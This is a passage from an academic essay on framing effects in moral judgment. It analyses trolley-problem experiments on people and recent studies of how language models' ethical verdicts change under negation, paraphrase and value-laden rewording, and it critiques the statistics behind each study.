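| Both at once | 18% | 45% | 37% |

Barak-Corren and Bazerman conclude that people give up the doctrine of double effect when they see the cases together, and either save the most lives or refuse to kill at all. In a later experiment without the option of doing nothing, participants again preferred the act that saved more lives.

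These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. Approving of diverting and disapproving of dropping is inconsistent only if it makes no moral difference whether a death is a means or a side effect, which philosophers still dispute. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite earlier work in which most people could not justify their different verdicts on the two cases. This suggests that people were not relying on that distinction, but a particularist will answer that they can respond to a difference they can't name.

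The joint question is also a new case, because dropping saves two more people than diverting. Even someone who would have used either switch alone has a reason to prefer dropping, so the fall in diverting from 75.5 to 18 percent doesn't mean that people had changed their verdict on it. The rise in doing nothing, from 24.5 to 37 percent, is harder to explain, because anyone who would rather divert than do nothing should not do nothing while she can still divert. But this rise was only borderline statistically significant, and in the joint case five other people die even if she diverts. Participants were also asked "What would you do?", so they gave a choice and not a verdict. A person might think she should drop the man but know that she couldn't. Barak-Corren and Bazerman saw this problem, and in their next experiment they asked a further group the question with "should" instead of "would".

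### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects threaten moral intuitions, by which he means moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. In outline, he argues:

1. The wording and order of cases make no difference to which acts are right.
2. People's moral intuitions often change with wording and order.
3. So those intuitions are often wrong, and people usually can't tell which ones.
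4. So nobody is justified in trusting a moral intuition without independent confirmation.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar argument about verdicts that change from week to week. Many philosophers think we should lose confidence when someone just as competent disagrees with us. A person who reverses her verdict disagrees with her earlier self, whom she can hardly dismiss as less competent.

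Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that Sinnott-Armstrong needs framing to be likely enough to decide what people believe, and that the published experiments leave moral intuitions looking much more reliable than he supposed. An example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of diverting the boxcar if they read Switch first, and 45 percent approve if they read Push first. With enough participants this difference will be highly significant statistically, but order may have decided the verdicts of only 15 percent of people. If the two orders are equally common, this effect of order shows only that at least 7.5 percent of the verdicts are wrong. (At least 47.5 percent of them must be wrong if there is one correct verdict on diverting, because people are almost evenly divided about it, but that is a problem of disagreement and not of framing.)

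Demaree-Cotton is right that step 4 doesn't follow from the existence of framing effects alone. But 15 percent is the minimum share of people whose verdicts depend on order. An order that leads some people to approve may lead others to condemn, and these opposite effects cancel out in the averages. The same two figures are compatible with order deciding the verdicts of up to 95 percent of people. A mistaken verdict that someone keeps under every wording also never shows up in these experiments, so small framing effects can't establish that intuitions are reliable.

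Some intuitions waver more than others. In the kidney study, participants often changed their answers on the hard pairs but almost never on the easy ones. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is therefore a weak objection to the intuition that torturing someone for fun is wrong, but a fairly strong one to choosing between moral theories based on intuitions about boxcars.

### "He should" and "he should not"

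Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how people and language models of GPT-4's generation answered moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and a preference for inaction is a moral view that one can apply consistently. But most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which isn't a moral view and meant that their advice could reverse when the question was put the other way round.

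Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested negation on 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. (The companies behind these models have released newer ones since.) In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or with "He should not rob the store", answering each sentence 30 times. Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with the first sentence and disagreement with the second as endorsing the robbery. Across all the dilemmas, the endorsement rates were:

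| Models | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial | 25% | 34% |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 21% |
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |

The two sentences are not exact opposites, because both are false if the robbery is optional. A model that consistently treated it as optional would disagree with both. This scoring would give that model the worst possible result, an endorsement rate of 0 percent for one sentence and 100 percent for the other, even though it had not contradicted itself.

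Elkins and Chun noticed this and had two people read 198 of the answers and the models' explanations. Only one answer treated the act as permitted but not required. This is fairly good evidence against the charitable reading, although the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before explaining their choice, which left little room for a third answer. The readers also found that the explanation contradicted the decision in 13 percent of the answers, and in 32 percent of those from the small open models. If a model disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong, it has probably mishandled the word "not".

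The readers' labels also make the effect look smaller. The scoring counted 102 answers in the sample as endorsements, but the readers found that 39 of them were not. From the labels, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models endorsed the act in 34 percent of answers to "should" and 26 percent of answers to "should not".

Each model also has an overall score, its highest endorsement rate under four wordings minus its lowest. The other two wordings, such as "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", change more than a "not", so a model may have good reason to treat them differently. Chance also inflates the score, since the highest and lowest of four samples will differ somewhat even if wording has no effect. Elkins and Chun estimated how much of each score was due to chance and subtracted it. This lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07, but Claude Haiku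 4.5's only from 0.71 to 0.67. All 16 models still varied more than chance would explain. Letting a model reason first seems to make its verdicts more consistent, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without its reasoning mode and 0.20 with it.

### A contradiction rate of 78 percent

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent in three small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of four scenarios, they asked the models three questions in the style of each of three ethical theories. They translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs.

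The 78 percent figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent.

Even those 19 are doubtful, because the questions are not equivalent. In the scenario with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One question is whether this lie is morally correct, given that it violates a universal duty. Another is whether telling her the truth is morally correct, given that it would put a rigid rule above her protection. A consistent judge could answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other. In a scenario about funding libraries, one question adds the relevant fact that the busy branches will become overwhelmed if the money is shared evenly.

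The models could answer in their own words without choosing a side, and many of their answers were versions of "it depends." In one pair, Llama's first answer made the correct choice depend on motives and consequences, and its second made it depend on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the conditions differed. But both answers could be true, and neither gave a verdict. The models also answered each question only once, so we can't tell how often their answers would have conflicted with identical wording.

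### How much is due to the wording?

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, provide the missing comparison. They had small models choose between two options in a dilemma, then reworded it to favour the option the model had rejected, and counted how often its choice flipped. They also counted the flips after a neutral paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on moral dilemmas, the results were:

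| Change of wording | Flips | Flips after a paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to particular values | 38.0% | 14.3% | +23.7 |
| Short-term or long-term effects | 11.5% | 15.5% | −4.0 |
| More vivid language | 12.9% | 12.7% | +0.2 |

Without the paraphrases, one might have concluded that all three changes affect the model's moral choices. With them, only the appeals to values clearly do. Simple subtraction slightly understates that effect, because two flips cancel out. Suppose the appeals alone would flip a share *f* of the choices, and ordinary instability independently flips 14.3 percent. A choice ends up flipped if exactly one of these things happens, so

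*f*(1 − 0.143) + (1 − *f*)(0.143) = 0.38

and *f* is about 0.33. So the appeals to values would flip about a third of the choices.

Hwang and colleagues gave more weight to flips that came with a large change in how often the model chose each option over repeated trials. By that measure, the wording about time did have an effect. It produced such flips in 5.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent after a paraphrase.

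However, the value-laden versions are not clearly equivalent to the originals. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who reads only the second description doesn't know that the post is harmful, and may reasonably be less willing to remove it. In medical cases, the wording about time flipped 79 percent of Llama's choices, compared with 42 percent after a paraphrase, but it is often reasonable to choose a treatment based on whether it helps now or in several months. The models also had to pick one of two options, so some flips may be between two permitted acts.

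The 14.3 percent may be better evidence of inconsistency than the 38 percent, because a neutral paraphrase is closer to an equivalent description. To measure how much of the 14.3 percent is due to the paraphrase, one would have to subtract the rate at which the model flips when it sees the original wording again.

### Holding a model to one theory

If models are inconsistent because they mix ethical theories, making them use only one might improve their verdicts. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested this on six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o4-mini. They either let a model draw on any theory or told it to use one, and either made it reason in four set steps or let it answer freely. Accuracy meant agreement with the answers supplied by three collections of everyday moral questions:

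| Format | Any theory | One theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Keeping to one moral theory made the models less accurate when they reasoned step by step, and made almost no difference otherwise. But the single-theory figures are averages across five very different theories, including one in which morality consists of rules that self-interested people would agree to. Some of these theories unsurprisingly fit ordinary moral opinion badly.

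The experiment also didn't measure whether the models gave the same verdict on equivalent cases, and keeping to one theory doesn't guarantee that they would. A model that considered only consequences could still approve of Ines and condemn Tomasz if it miscounted the people in danger at the warehouse, while one that also considered duties could judge them alike.
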